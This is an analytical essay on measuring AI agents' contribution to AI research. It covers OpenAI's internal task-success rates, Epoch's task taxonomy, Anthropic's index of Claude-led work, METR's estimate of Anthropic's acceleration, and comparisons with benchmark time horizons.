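AI companies now keep records of what their researchers ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed. The tasks come from real research, so they don't depend on what a benchmark maker could find and grade. But the records have their own selection problems, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and the companies choose what counts as success and what to publish.

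### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI published two reports on agents in its own research in autumn 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, describes how OpenAI sorted the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by how long each would take a person, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The results exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, which makes the data cleaner but probably favours work with a checkable answer, as benchmarks do.

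OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 3.6 |

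By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the gain doesn't measure ability alone.

The September report suggests that delegation changed in two opposing ways. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, a task they usually complete. But researchers also began to delegate more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person accounts for length but not for other kinds of difficulty. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar move toward longer tasks among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours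 grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, also rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Part of the improvement in success may therefore have come from more expensive models or more computation per task.

OpenAI's agents finished only a minority of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, but they completed others with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in this band involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI could still announce in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do tasks of a few days, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction.

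### Which kinds of work agents finish

Success also varied by type of work. According to EconoTimes, from August 1 to October 18 agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving (running a finished model and answering users' requests). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% may include tasks that succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

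OpenAI's low figure for inference code fits the results of InferenceBench much better than those of AutoLab. On InferenceBench, agents that had to set up a complete server did worse than random search. Inference code is largely performance engineering, and the best models beat the expert's solution on AutoLab's system optimization tasks, but AutoLab's programs are small and self-contained.

MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench have no close equivalent to monitoring. The nearest test is probably OpenAI's internal evaluation on debugging real research experiments, where GPT-6 Astra scored 78%. This score may be close to 79% only by coincidence, since finding the cause of a known fault is a different task from noticing a fault.

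A high success rate on monitoring could also be easy to reach. If nine out of ten checks found nothing wrong, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 90% of the time. The value of monitoring depends on how many real faults the agent catches and how many false alarms it raises, and a single success rate combines the two. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than inference tasks, which would explain some of the 54-point gap.

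Even so, the gap is large enough for a change in the mix to look like progress. Suppose all delegated tasks were inference code at first, and monitoring later made up 39% of them. With no improvement in either category, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. Nothing suggests OpenAI's mix changed this much, but a smaller shift could account for several percentage points.

Researchers' opinions broadly agree with the evidence on open-ended work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may have begun to contribute ideas as well.

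### Real work as a set of weights

Weighting a benchmark suite by a laboratory's real work requires a list of that work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* provides one, modelled on O\*NET, a long-standing system for classifying occupations. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Epoch AI wants to show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers, but it calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks.

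OpenAI used these categories in its September report. The table sets them beside the contents of three suites.

| Phase | Work in a laboratory | MLE-bench | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | None | None | None |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choice of method | Choice of method | Little, since the paper supplies the method |
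| Build | Code and datasets | Code | Code | Code (44% of rubric items) |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Training on one GPU | Short training runs, one kernel | Experiments on one GPU (49% of items) |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Enough to pick a submission | Mainly the scaling problem | Matching the paper's results (7% of items) |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None | None | None |

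The suites concentrate on building and small runs. None of the three assesses whether an agent can decide which project to stop, divide computing resources among teams, watch a long training run, serve a model to users or help a colleague whose experiment has broken. AutoLab and InferenceBench cover serving, but no major public suite covers the other activities.

Some of this missing work is clearly useful. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. A benchmark of Kaggle competitions would not measure this benefit.

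OpenAI's data show what agents do more clearly than how people spend their time. In its September report, OpenAI sorts the text that agents produce by Epoch AI's categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. Because these are shares of delegated work, a score weighted by them would give little weight to the work researchers keep for themselves. Agents are probably worst at that work, so the score would be too high.

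The November report has a tally that comes closer to measuring people's time. It counts researchers' contributions in workweeks, though OpenAI describes it as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of hours. The tally can't supply weights for kinds of task because it groups work by research area, and a week of safety research could go into writing code, running experiments or reading results. But it does show how quickly the mix of real work can change. Work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and partly because staff moved into it after a security incident in July.

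OpenAI expects automation to shift researchers' effort toward the tasks that are hardest to automate. Suppose that researchers once split their time equally between monitoring and inference code, and that agents succeed on 79% of the monitoring work and 25% of the inference work. The agents score 52% when the results are weighted by these old hours. If people then stop doing the work that agents complete, 22% of their remaining time goes to monitoring and 78% to inference code. The same agents score 37% when the results are weighted by the new hours. The old hours are better for measuring how much work agents have taken over, and the new hours are better for judging how much agents could help with what is left.

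Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, with each task weighted by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is an easier standard than finishing without help. Claude also provides some of the ratings. Despite these weaknesses, the index provides information that no benchmark suite can, because its weights come from real work.

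### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, studied how all this work affected the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two or three full-time staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores of internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

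METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago, a broader claim than what METR measured.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned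 to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Like Epoch AI's original, this index depends on its mix of benchmarks, so a doubling could reflect real progress in programming and mathematics but be little evidence of progress in research judgment. METR's internal evidence could have corrected for this, but readers can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have resolved the question.

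METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

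Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms contributed between half and two thirds of the old rate and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments, and in a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the final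 estimate for labour is a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index unless Claude also greatly speeds up work it doesn't lead. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August had taken people no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, researchers would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, they would have had to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. The share that Claude leads was growing quickly and may have been much higher by October. But the comparison is a reason to treat the tenfold estimate, which Cotra calls very uncertain, with caution.

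Google reports a smaller effect than Anthropic does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but says that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. Google's agents may be weaker or less widely used than Anthropic's. The two companies may also be measuring different things, since a model can improve faster on benchmarks without every stage of research getting faster.

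### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these internal records contradict the popular charts of time horizons. He estimates horizons at 80% success by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

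The OpenAI figure is plausible. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's success rates with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 |

This calculation is rough because two points fix the curve exactly, leaving none to test it, and because the 80% horizon lies far below the two to eight hours that the data cover. But the result is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it shows how much the horizon depends on the choice of 80%. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts. At 50%, the internal horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, which is slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found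 on METR's tasks.

The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and looks too long for an 80% horizon. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, but at 50% success. If a model's chance of success falls with task length at a typical rate (β = 0.5 in METR's formula), its 80% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, or roughly four hours. That is about 20 times OpenAI's internal horizon, rather than 133 times. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, which may partly explain the difference from Naam's estimate. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models, seem more plausible than the larger ones.

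Several differences in definition could explain much of the remaining gap. METR builds its tasks so that a capable person can finish them from the instructions, whereas researchers sometimes delegate tasks that are vague, impossible or dependent on a broken system. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.5, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of almost 7, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

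METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed specialists new to the projects, while OpenAI estimates the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a task in its two-hour band might have taken one of METR's testers most of a day. OpenAI's horizon would then be longer on METR's scale.

The tasks researchers choose to delegate could skew the comparison in either direction. Researchers who delegate only what they expect an agent to manage will raise its success rate, while those who try agents on hard problems because a failure wastes little of their time will lower it. Researchers may also change the goal of a task that the agent was doing correctly, which never happens in a benchmark because the instructions are fixed.

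Some of the gap is probably real. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to judge the result, and METR's agents did worse on messier work. The internal records are good evidence that a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can take over a researcher's work for three days. They are much weaker evidence for a particular ratio. To measure that ratio, a company would have to give people a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegate, record how long they take, and judge their work by the same standard as the agents'.
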